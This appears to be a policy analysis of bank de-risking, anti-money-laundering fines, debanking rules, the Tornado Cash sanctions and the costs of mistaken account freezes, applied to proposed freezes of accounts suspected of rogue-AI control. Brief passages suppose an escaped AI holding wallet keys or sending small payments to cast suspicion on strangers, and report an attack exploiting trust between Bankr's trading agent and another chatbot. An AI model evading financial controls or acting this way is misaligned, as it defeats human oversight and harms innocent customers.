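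### Why a bank might turn away innocent customers

Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a small charity and would be fined $20 million if the charity turned out to be laundering money. The expected fine exceeds the bank's earnings once the yearly chance of a fine is above 1 in 100,000. At a chance of 2 in 100,000, the bank would save money by dropping every charity of this kind, even though nearly all of them would be innocent. A customer who brought in $2 million a year would be worth keeping even at a risk of almost 10%.

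These numbers are assumed, but real fines can be large. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) cites penalties of $50 million for AmSouth Bank and $25 million for Riggs Bank for failing to report suspicious activity. Banks pay no fine for reporting an innocent customer. One such false report named Bob Dole, the former senator and presidential candidate. After a wrongful refusal, the bank may lose a customer and get some bad publicity, but the customer bears most of the harm.

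### How more reports can carry less information

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built a mathematical model of how such fines affect the reports banks send to the authorities. In the model, the bank pays to monitor a payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether the payment is money laundering. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so it either files a short report or doesn't. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank.

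The bank will therefore report even a payment that looks innocent if:

(chance that it is laundering) × (chance that the government finds out) × (fine) > cost of a report

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 payments are laundering and that the bank's signal is right for 90% of laundering payments and 90% of legitimate ones. The bank will find 1,080 payments suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. If it reports only those 1,080, a reported payment has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, compared with 1% for all payments. For the remaining 8,920 payments, the chance is about 0.1%.

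Suppose a report costs the bank $50 and monitoring costs $9 per payment. The government investigates each group of payments in proportion to how likely laundering is, so it would uncover 74% of the laundering in the reported group and 1% in the unreported one. The model gives three results, depending on the fine.

| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reported payments that are laundering | Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 |
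|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Doesn't monitor or report | 0 | None reported | About 9 |
| $160,000 to about $4.5 million | Reports suspicious payments | 1,080 | 8.3% | About 67 |
| Above about $4.5 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | About 9 |

With the highest fines, the government receives nine times as many reports as with moderate ones but prosecutes far fewer launderers. When the bank reports every payment, investigators can't tell from the reports where to look, so they do no better than with no reports at all. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". Society ends up worse off than with no fines, because the bank has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

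More surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything. Legislators who feared a catastrophe from rogue AI might threaten banks with enormous fines, and if the model applies, this could hide the few useful warnings among thousands of useless ones.

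The American figures loosely fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and the count leaves out cases in which investigators used a bank's report to prove a more serious crime.

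Italian evidence, however, suggests that pressure on banks can produce useful information, at least when it comes from inspectors who look at how the bank works. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate fines improve reporting and only excessive ones make it worse. Real reports also contain several pages of detail, so investigators can sort them in a way that the model rules out.

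Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider how its report makes other banks' reports less informative. Takáts published a later version of the paper in 2011.

### Closed accounts near the Mexican border

A report to the authorities doesn't in itself stop customers from using their money, but it can count against them when the bank decides whether to keep their account. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found this when it studied banks near the Mexican border. *Bank Secrecy Act* (GAO, 2018) draws on a survey of a nationally representative sample of 406 banks, including all 115 that operated in the border region.

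GAO estimated that 80% of the border banks (±11 percentage points) had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The most common reason was that the bank had filed suspicious activity reports on the account. Of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed, three had policies that generally required them to close an account automatically after one to four reports, and two others would automatically review it. Some bank employees told GAO that they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. A customer could therefore lose an account over activity that the bank's own employees didn't find suspicious, though GAO didn't measure how often that happened.

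Ordinary business practices near the U.S.-Mexico border can look like money laundering. For example, American produce distributors often pay Mexican farmers by wire transfer, and the farmers may immediately withdraw the money in cash to pay their workers. One bank stopped serving wholesalers who exported used clothing to Mexico because many separate buyers crossed the border and paid cash for pallets of clothes, and the bank concluded that it couldn't tell where the money came from. It was probably right, but not knowing the source of the money isn't evidence that any particular wholesaler was a criminal.

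An estimated 80% of border banks also limited or refused accounts for some high-risk types of business because those customers attracted more attention from regulators. GAO treats this as a possible sign of de-risking. A representative of one bank said it had stopped serving money services businesses, which include firms that send money abroad, to stay in good standing with its regulator. Another representative said many banks had stopped serving cross-border businesses after a large enforcement action. That action was against HSBC, which faced penalties of more than $1.9 billion in 2012 for breaching money-laundering and sanctions rules.

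The percentages are shares of banks, so a bank that closed one account in three years counts as much as one that closed thousands. Two very large banks made most of the 2016 closures that banks counted for GAO. They closed less than half a percent of their accounts, but one of them still closed more than 33,000 personal accounts outside the border region that year.

### Exporters who lost their banks' connections

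De-risking can also harm people whose bank still wants to serve them. A small bank in eastern Europe may be unable to send dollars abroad by itself, so it relies on a correspondent bank, usually a large international one, to process its foreign payments. If the correspondent ends the relationship, the small bank's customers lose part of their access to foreign markets.

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) combines confidential records of correspondent banking relationships that ended after stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules with data on individual firms' exports from emerging European countries. Companies that borrowed from the affected banks exported less. Some stopped exporting, and others sold less abroad.

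In the version accepted for publication, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that small and medium-sized firms suffered most. Higher sales at home made up for only part of the lost exports, so the firms' total revenue and employment fell, and some firms closed. The drop in firms' exports was large enough to appear in country-level export figures for individual products.

*How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* offers better evidence of cause and effect than GAO's survey because it relies on an unexpected change by an American regulator. A Serbian furniture exporter, for example, had no influence over that change, so its own problems are unlikely to have caused the correspondent bank to leave. Such a firm could lose business without being accused of anything. A freeze on a payment company suspected of serving a rogue AI could similarly affect every shop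 that used the company, although the size of that effect is unknown.

### Risk, regulation or profit

Banks argue that many closures aren't due to excessive caution. Some customers are criminals. When the police identified "funnel accounts", in which people deposit cash in one part of the country and others quickly withdraw it elsewhere, banks closed accounts of that kind. An estimated 80% of border banks told GAO that they had closed accounts because customers hadn't answered questions adequately. A bank that can't find out what an account is for has a reasonable case for closing it.

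Banks drop other customers because they don't bring in enough money. In April 2023 the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking, based on consultations with more than three dozen public and private organisations. It concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions (Rosenberg, 2023, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*). The strategy focused on three groups: smaller money services businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones.

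However, profit depends partly on the rules. If a money transmitter brings a bank $3,000 a year and the required checks cost $5,000, the bank loses money on an account that would be profitable if the checks cost $2,000. A bank that closes the account is then doing so both to save money and because of regulation. The law firm Davis Polk argues in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury played down compliance costs and the government's part in them. Davis Polk's clients include banks, which gives it some reason to blame regulators, but Rosenberg herself listed compliance costs among the things that determine profitability.

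The causes are also hard to separate in GAO's figures. Border counties that lost bank branches between 2013 and 2016 had about ten times as many suspicious activity reports per dollar deposited as those that didn't. Banks may have closed these branches because they feared regulators, or because the counties had more crime. Counties with younger and richer populations were also more likely to lose branches, possibly because more of their residents banked by phone. GAO concluded that money-laundering risk probably contributed to the closures, but it could not isolate the effect of the rules.

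The Treasury's definition of de-risking also reduces the number of cases counted, because it covers only "wholesale, indiscriminate" decisions about broad categories of customer. A bank that writes a one-page assessment of each charity before dropping it might fall outside the definition, even if it never intended to keep any of them.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* lists the strategy's proposals, which include more consistent expectations from examiners and a review of the notices that banks send before closing accounts. Rosenberg warned that de-risking pushes money out of the regulated system. GAO similarly told Congress that channels outside banks are less transparent and more exposed to laundering. Dropping a suspicious customer may reassure a bank, but it makes the money harder for the authorities to trace.

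### New rules on fair banking and account closures

Since 2025, American policy has shifted towards stopping banks from refusing lawful customers. In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to look for "politicized or unlawful debanking". According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026), the order defines this as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank dislikes their lawful business for political reasons.

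The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) listed nine kinds of business that banks had restricted, including coal mining, firearms, private prisons and digital assets. Banks often worried about how a relationship would look, rather than whether the customer would break the law or fail to repay a loan. With digital assets, they more often cited financial crime.

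The OCC published its final report on 14 October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and hundreds of individual decisions. It concluded that policies on "reputation risk" had lacked clear standards. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* adds that the restrictions may have hit smaller businesses harder, while exceptions protected lucrative customers. We would expect this pattern if banks weigh possible fines against the profit from each customer, although the risk here was bad publicity rather than a money-laundering penalty.

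Closing an account can quickly affect people far from the bank. After Bank of America closed the accounts of Indigenous Advance, a religious charity, the charity's Ugandan employees had to wait for their pay, according to its lawyers, quoted in The Pathway's *Conservative, Christian groups were among those cited as ‘reputational risks’ by banks* (2026).

The political origins of the OCC's report limit its value as evidence. Before ordering the review, Trump had claimed that banks discriminated against conservatives. The OCC also found banks refusing Democratic-leaning organisations, and it did not rule that any bank had broken the law. JPMorgan told CBS News (*Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*) that a now-defunct payment company it owned had fallen short of its standards when it closed the accounts of merchants selling Trump-related goods.

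The OCC has stopped examining banks for reputation risk, which removes one reason for refusing customers. But the fair-banking order would probably not help someone whose bank refused to deal with her AI agent, because using an agent is neither a political belief nor, for most people, a business. A company that sells AI agents might argue that it runs a lawful business, but it would still have to show that the bank objected to it for political rather than security reasons.

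British rules focus on how banks close accounts. After the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts in 2023, the government promised customers more protection. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment companies must give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, before closing an account and explain the decision in writing. Exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime.

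These rules would help a customer whose bank wanted to close her account because it looked automated, since she could respond to a specific explanation. But they govern the end of the contract, so they wouldn't by themselves stop the bank from holding her money in the meantime. A suspicion that a rogue AI was stealing or laundering money would also trigger the exceptions.

### Sanctions and charities

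Sanctions give banks an even stronger reason to be cautious. American law generally allows civil penalties for a prohibited payment even if the bank didn't know it was prohibited. A company's property can also count as blocked if people on the sanctions list together own at least half of the company, so a bank may have to trace a chain of owners before approving a payment, which takes longer than refusing it. The largest penalties, such as the nearly $9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay in 2014, have punished deliberate evasion, but that may do little to reassure a bank employee deciding whether to approve a $4,000 transfer to Syria.

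De-risking affects charities because they often work in countries where sanctioned groups hold territory. In 2020, 62.5% of nonprofit organisations had trouble with financial services, including some that were running programmes for the US government (Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking*). That figure combines minor inconveniences with lost accounts, which a Charity & Security Network survey published in 2017 reported separately. That survey found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had some difficulty. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while about 6% had lost an account.

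A delayed transfer can do as much damage as an account closure if a charity is buying fuel for a hospital. Surveys like these can't show how many of the delays were excessive, because banks may have had good reason to question some transfers.

The obvious remedy is to exempt legitimate payments. In December 2022, UN Security Council Resolution 2664 created a humanitarian exemption from the asset freezes in the Council's sanctions programmes. It allows UN bodies, charities taking part in UN aid plans and certain other organisations to make payments needed to deliver humanitarian aid or support basic human needs. Until then, only a few country programmes, such as those for Somalia and Afghanistan, had such exemptions. The US Treasury issued matching permissions for many of its own sanctions later that month.

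The resolution removed much of the legal doubt about which payments UN freezes allow, but it doesn't require banks to process them. A bank still earns very little from a $4,000 transfer and still has to check that the charity and the purpose qualify. Exemptions also can't help if a correspondent bank in another country refuses the payment under different rules. An exemption for authorised AI agents would have the same weakness, because it would protect banks that chose to deal with them without giving banks a reason to do so.

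### Tornado Cash

The American sanctions on Tornado Cash are the nearest precedent for freezing money because of software. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on the Ethereum network. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and keep a secret code. They can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Thieves used the mixer to hide stolen funds. Other people used it for privacy, because anyone can look up an Ethereum address and see every payment to and from it. One user, for example, wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers' attention.

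On 8 August 2022, OFAC added the mixer Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, along with the addresses of its smart contracts, the programs that run its pools. It alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was nearly all the money that had passed through the mixer, so it included lawful users' money. American users could no longer legally withdraw what they had deposited. Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin at the listed addresses, and GitHub suspended the accounts of people who had developed the software.

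The next day, someone began sending 0.1 ether, worth roughly $170, from Tornado Cash to the addresses of well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. Nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum, so hundreds of addresses had a direct link to a sanctioned service, whether or not their owners had heard of it.

Some companies' filters treated these people as risky. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun said that Aave, a lending service, had blocked his address after a stranger sent him 0.1 ether. Aave's developers, who relied on outside screening data, later changed the filter and restored access for people who had merely received such a payment. The exchange dYdX had also blocked customers because a small part of their money had once passed through the mixer, even when they didn't know it. It lifted some of the blocks.

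These were access blocks, not freezes. Aave's website refused certain addresses, but their owners kept their money in their own wallets and, with enough technical knowledge, could still reach the underlying programs directly. But the blocks went further than OFAC had asked, because OFAC had sanctioned the mixer, not everyone who had ever received money from it.

OFAC responded on 13 September, five weeks after the listing. It said that Americans who had received these unsolicited payments technically had to treat them as blocked property and report them, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against people who reported late if they had no other connection with sanctions. This was a sensible way to deal with a prank, but it left bystanders relying on OFAC's discretion.

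Six Tornado Cash users sued with financial support from Coinbase. They argued that the law lets OFAC block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and that the smart contracts weren't anyone's property. The developers had given up control of the main contracts in 2020, after a public procedure with more than 1,000 participants, so nobody could alter them, delete them or stop others from using them. A federal judge in Texas rejected the argument in August 2023. He treated Tornado Cash as an association that could have an interest in the contracts.

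On 26 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that no one can own something if no one can exclude others from it. North Korean hackers could use the contracts even with the sanctions in place. The judges accepted that the government had a real security problem but thought Congress would have to update the 1977 law to deal with it. On 21 March 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list, more than two and a half years after adding it.

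The ruling wouldn't necessarily protect a rogue AI. It concerned programs that nobody could change, and left open whether OFAC could block contracts that someone still controlled. An AI that holds a wallet's keys can keep others out, unlike an unchangeable program that anyone can use. The coins are also easier to describe as property than the mixer's code. A court would still have to decide whose property they were, since an AI isn't a legal person.

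### What carries over to AI agents

The risk that banks will refuse too many customers depends heavily on whether legislators would punish them for serving a rogue AI. No current rule does so specifically. If one did, and wrongful freezes still cost banks little, banks would have the same reason to refuse a two-person company with an unusual AI agent as they now have to refuse small charities. Large companies would be safer, partly because banks earn more from them and partly because they can afford to answer banks' questions.

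Dismissed flags could also count against an agent's account. Suppose a bank flags the account four times for paying suppliers at night, and an employee dismisses each flag. A rule that counts flags, like those at the three border banks, could still close the account. Tornado Cash suggests that anyone could cast suspicion on others cheaply. If screening companies labelled certain addresses as belonging to a rogue AI, the AI or a prankster could send small payments from those addresses to thousands of strangers.

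In other respects, banks can restrict AI agents with less harm to customers. A bank can refuse a piece of software and keep the customer, as several did in October 2026, but it can't separate a charity from its work in Somalia. A customer who loses an agent may only have to pay bills by hand. That advantage disappears if a company can't operate without its agents, or if the bank can't tell the agent from the customer and has to restrict the whole account.

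Profit may also push banks in the other direction. They earn little from a small money transmitter but may hope to earn a lot from some AI agents, especially their own. They also have commercial reasons to shut out other companies' agents, so outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-interest, as they do with de-risking.

Missing an account controlled by a rogue AI could also do far more harm than missing a money launderer's account, which is the main reason to tolerate more wrongful refusals. But that reason supports a broad power, and legislators who accept it should expect the burden to fall on many ordinary customers, even if the law mentions only rogue AI.

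## What a mistaken freeze costs and how well it can be undone

If a broad power to freeze accounts would mostly affect ordinary customers, the case for it depends on how much a mistaken freeze harms them and how much of that harm remains after the bank lifts the freeze. Nobody has measured the harm from freezes for suspected AI control, so the best evidence comes from automated filters that cut many people off from their money for other reasons.

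### Mass errors by automated filters

Two of the cases below led to consent orders with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against banks. A consent order is a settlement that a company accepts without admitting wrongdoing. The third case involved a state government.

| Case | People affected | Known error rate | Time without the money | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
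| Wells Fargo, account freezes | More than 1 million | None | At least two weeks on average | Over $160 million |
| Bank of America, benefit cards | More than 100,000 flagged | None | Weeks, sometimes months | Rejected claims, a lump sum for the delay, and more for those who could prove larger losses |
| Michigan, MiDAS fraud findings | About 50,000 | About 70% of unappealed findings | Often years | $20.8 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement |

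Wells Fargo used software to pick out accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, and employees then reviewed them. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on the bank, from at least 2011 to October 2016 it usually froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. A customer with one doubtful $500 cheque could lose the use of her wages and savings. The freeze ended when the bank closed the accounts and returned the money. The CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" and said the bank could have taken less harmful steps, but the CFPB's findings don't include how many of the deposits were fraudulent. Compensation averaged roughly $160 a customer.

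The order required Wells Fargo to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another measure short of a full freeze, when that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The CFPB ended the order in January 2025, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* (2025) reports. This approach would be harder to apply to a suspected rogue AI. A bank can separate a bad cheque from the rest of the balance, but if it suspects that the wrong party controls the account, it has reason to distrust every payment.

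Bank of America's filter harmed people who had asked for help. During the pandemic, the bank issued prepaid cards carrying unemployment benefits for twelve states. When cardholders reported payments they hadn't made, employees could compare locations, check ATM footage or call the customer. Reports surged in the summer of 2020, and some came from criminals who were collecting benefits themselves and wanted more, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*.

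From 28 September, the bank ran these reports through a filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the account without investigating further. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on Bank of America counts about 188,000 rejected reports from people the bank had wrongly turned down. Some cardholders fell behind on bills, faced eviction or had their cars repossessed.

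When the bank wrote to Californians to reject their reports, it at first didn't mention the freeze. To get their money back, customers generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. In March 2021 it replaced the freezes with blocks that customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself.

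Michigan later reviewed the decisions made by MiDAS, its automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, so the system's error rates are better known. The comparison with freezes is looser because the state stopped people's benefits and took money from their wages and tax refunds instead of freezing their funds.

Michigan's complete review of MiDAS fraud findings reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also taken part, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The investigators may have prevented some mistakes, or they may have received different kinds of case, but many errors remained even when they took part. News reports often give MiDAS a higher error rate of 93%, which matches the results of the state's first, partial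 review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

Most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't intended to commit fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them across the weeks. A carpenter who earned $9,000 in January and then lost his job would therefore appear to be earning almost $700 a week in March, while claiming benefits. This kind of averaging was behind 72% of the 6,872 reversals reported partway through the review in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*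 (2017). A filter for rogue AIs could make a similar mistake if it treated a month's total spending as evidence of what an agent was doing on a particular day.

The harm to people lasted much longer than the errors. Gretchen Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes claimants who lost their homes, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. The state could repay the money, but repayment didn't restore their credit records.

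### A small firm without its account

A business and a person on benefits depend on their accounts in different ways. Suppose the furniture maker in the earlier examples sells online and has eight employees. One AI agent buys timber, another pays suppliers, and a third runs the website on rented servers. Assume the firm spends an average of $3,000 a day, including $16,000 in wages every second Friday, and keeps $81,000 at one bank. On a Thursday morning, the bank freezes the account on suspicion that a rogue AI controls it.

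A freeze that lasts an hour probably does little harm. If a $2,400 payment for oak fails, the buying agent repeats it once the freeze ends, and the boards arrive a day late at worst. But agents may respond to a failed payment before anyone at the firm notices it. The buying agent might order from a more expensive merchant or charge a company credit card. It might also retry the payment twenty times, which could make the account look more suspicious.

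A three-day freeze covers payday, so the firm can't pay its employees the $16,000 it owes them, and some may be late with their rent. Suppliers' automatic withdrawals fail, so a supplier may demand payment in advance next time. The website probably stays up, because hosting companies often allow some time after a failed charge. But if the agents run on prepaid credit that expires on Saturday, they stop, and somebody has to process the weekend's orders by hand. The firm could probably recover, though it might lose a few customers.

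After thirty days, the firm has missed at least two paydays and run up about $90,000 in bills. The hosting company may have taken the website down, and some staff have probably found other jobs. The bank then returns the $81,000, which is less than the firm owes. Income from sales during the freeze could cover the difference, but only if the bank accepted incoming payments. Bank of America refused new benefit payments into the accounts it froze.

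The firm's reserve, enough for 27 days of costs, is typical. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute studied about 600,000 small American businesses and found that the median firm could pay its costs for 27 days without income, while a quarter could last less than 13 days. A freeze is worse than a loss of income because it also blocks access to the reserve. A firm with all its money at one bank has to delay bills or borrow from the first day.

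Keeping savings at a second bank would help, but about a quarter of firms don't have enough total reserves to last through a two-week freeze like those at Wells Fargo. These figures cover JPMorgan customers in 2015 and don't show how many firms close when their cash runs out. They suggest that a freeze of a few days mainly endangers firms with a payroll due and no other account, while a freeze of two weeks or more could threaten a substantial share of healthy small firms.

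### Pooled accounts, shared models and open trades

Firms that sell AI agents may pool their customers' money. Suppose an agent company keeps the balances of 2,000 customers in one bank account and privately records how much belongs to each. If one agent makes a suspicious payment, the bank sees only the company's account, and freezing it cuts off all 2,000 customers from their money. The same can happen with stablecoins, because issuers usually freeze a whole address, whoever owns the coins there. An agent company could reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate account or address. That costs more, but it would let the bank or issuer freeze only one customer's money.

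Separate accounts don't help if many firms use the same AI model. Suppose a developer updates a model that 5,000 small firms rely on, and the new version pays all their invoices at midnight. A bank's filter might flag all of the firms that night. If each review takes half an hour and the bank has twenty reviewers, the last firm would wait about sixteen working days. Firms often get through a bad week by asking suppliers for more time, but here the suppliers might be waiting for the same reviewers. If the bank noticed that the firms all used the same model, it could clear most of the accounts much faster by calling the developer.

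Freezing a trading agent's account creates a different problem, because a freeze preserves the assets but not their value. Suppose an agent has bought $50,000 of ether with $10,000 of its principal's money and $40,000 of borrowed money. If the price falls by 20%, the principal loses her whole stake. Without the freeze, she might have sold after a 5% fall and lost $2,500. A bank or exchange could block withdrawals but still let her close the position, which would protect her from most of the loss. This carries some risk if a rogue AI does control the account, because it could deliberately sell at a low price to another account it controls. The exchange could limit that risk by carrying out the sale itself at the market price.

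On 19 May 2026, Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, posted that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and that it had "temporarily locked things down". Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), which reproduces the post, reports that Bankr stopped all swaps, transfers and launches of new tokens. Customers whose wallets the attacker hadn't touched therefore lost the use of the service too.

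Bankr suspected theft, not a rogue AI. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had exploited the trust between Bankr's agent and Grok, another company's chatbot, to get transactions approved. If so, the agent was following a human thief's instructions. Yu Xian linked three addresses holding about $440,000 to the attacker.

Stopping everyone was easier to justify here than it would be on a vague suspicion of AI control, because Bankr had evidence of a theft and might not have known which wallet was next. Bankr's agent told one user that confirmed transactions can't be reversed, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026). The halt seems to have been closer to an access block than a freeze, because Bankr told affected users to move their remaining tokens to new wallets, which they could do only if the tokens weren't locked.

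Bankr promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". That clearly covers stolen coins, but it may not cover money a customer lost because she couldn't sell during the halt. A mistaken freeze would mostly cause the second kind of loss.

### Explanations and appeals

A customer can correct a mistake faster if she knows what it is. In money-laundering cases, "tipping-off" rules often prevent the bank from telling her. In Britain, bank employees can commit an offence by revealing that they have reported a customer, if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report about them.

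These rules concern suspected crime, so they might not apply to a bank that suspected only that an AI was in control. The bank could ask the furniture maker which agent had paid the six new suppliers. Once it also suspected theft or laundering and reported it, the bank would have to be much more careful. A rogue AI might also read the firm's email, so the bank would do better to phone the owner or ask her to visit a branch.

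Knowing the reason for a freeze helps only if someone can act on the account holder's reply. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that a state audit found people had missed the appeal deadline because the agency hadn't notified them properly. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, while 62,784 went unappealed. The state later reversed about 44,000 of the unappealed findings, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

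Those 44,000 reversals are strong evidence against relying on customers to correct a filter's mistakes. People who had done nothing fraudulent mostly didn't appeal, and the state found the errors only by checking every case itself. A bank could review each AI-related freeze within a day or two, whether or not the customer complained, and release the money if it missed the deadline. The number of reviewers would then limit how many accounts the bank could freeze at once. Bank of America had no such limit. It froze accounts after acknowledging in a September 2020 internal presentation that reviewing specific ones would be "unmanageable" because there were so many.

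### Access to money during a freeze

A customer needs some of her money while the review continues. British courts can already allow living and business expenses under an account freezing order, and a bank could make a similar allowance without a court. For example, it could let the furniture maker keep paying her eight employees their usual wages and her landlord the usual rent. A rogue AI could exploit this only if it had put an accomplice on the payroll before the bank became suspicious. The allowance would prevent much of the damage in the three-day example at little risk, and is probably the most useful remedy for a small firm.

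The hosting bill is harder to handle. If the firm can't pay it, the website goes down, but if a rogue AI is running on those servers, paying the bill keeps the AI running. The hosting company might agree to store the firm's data and keep a basic shop page online while it suspends the agents. The bank and the hosting company would have to cooperate quickly, and they may have no arrangement for doing so.

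American rules on disputed payments could be a model for another way to share the cost of a delay. A bank must ordinarily investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised payment within ten business days, but it can take up to 45 days if it credits her with the disputed amount in the meantime. A similar rule for AI-related freezes could let a bank keep an account frozen for longer only if it lent the customer enough for her ordinary bills. The bank would have a reason to finish investigating quickly. The existing rule covers only consumers, so the furniture maker couldn't use it.

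### Who pays for the mistake

Compensation has usually arrived long after the harm. Wells Fargo changed its practice in 2016, but the CFPB didn't issue its order until December 2022. In Michigan, people sued in 2015, the state agreed to pay in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval fifteen months later, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Many of the people accused got nothing from that settlement. Lawyers listed only about 8,100 of roughly 40,000 people as eligible, partly because the state had to have seized their assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database. Carr estimates that about 3,000 plaintiffs would share the money.

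British consumers and small businesses have a quicker option in the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order a bank to pay more than £400,000 in compensation. But the bank first gets several weeks to answer the complaint, and the ombudsman's investigation can take months more. The ombudsman mainly compensates people for unfair treatment or avoidable delay, so a bank that had reasonable grounds for a freeze and corrected its mistake promptly might owe nothing. This process could work well for AI-related freezes that lasted too long, but it would be too slow to save a firm that missed payroll because of a freeze.

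Legal immunity can rule out compensation. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicions they report, and protects anyone who blocks property in good faith under a sanctions order. In Britain, Jayesh Shah sued his bank, HSBC, for more than $300 million after it delayed his payments and reported them as suspicious. He lost in 2012 because the judge accepted that the bank's suspicion was genuine.

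Governments don't always have such protection. In the MiDAS litigation, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The court also held that governmental immunity was no defence, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. The decision rests on Michigan's constitution and doesn't apply to private banks.

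If legislators want banks to freeze accounts on suspicion of AI control, banks will ask for immunity, because without it they might hesitate even when the evidence is good. But full immunity would mean that wrongful freezes cost the bank almost nothing, and banks already have reasons to freeze too readily. Legislators could instead protect a bank for a hold of up to three days and make it liable for losses after that. The bank could then act in an emergency but would still have a financial reason to review the freeze promptly.

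English freezing injunctions deal with the problem more directly. The applicant promises to pay for the harm if the freeze proves wrongful, and the judge can demand security in case the applicant can't afford it. Such a promise would suit an AI developer that asked a court to freeze money it believed its escaped model controlled. The developer would have better evidence than any bank, and would check it carefully if a mistake could cost millions.

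Public authorities are much less likely to make that promise. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that a financial regulator seeking a freezing injunction to protect the public didn't normally have to make it. For account freezing orders, a British court can award compensation only if none of the money is forfeited and the circumstances are exceptional. The redress for Bank of America's cardholders also excluded people whose accounts the bank had frozen at the state's request. An innocent firm might therefore have the weakest claim to compensation when a government ordered the freeze, which is also when it would have had the least chance of persuading its bank to help.

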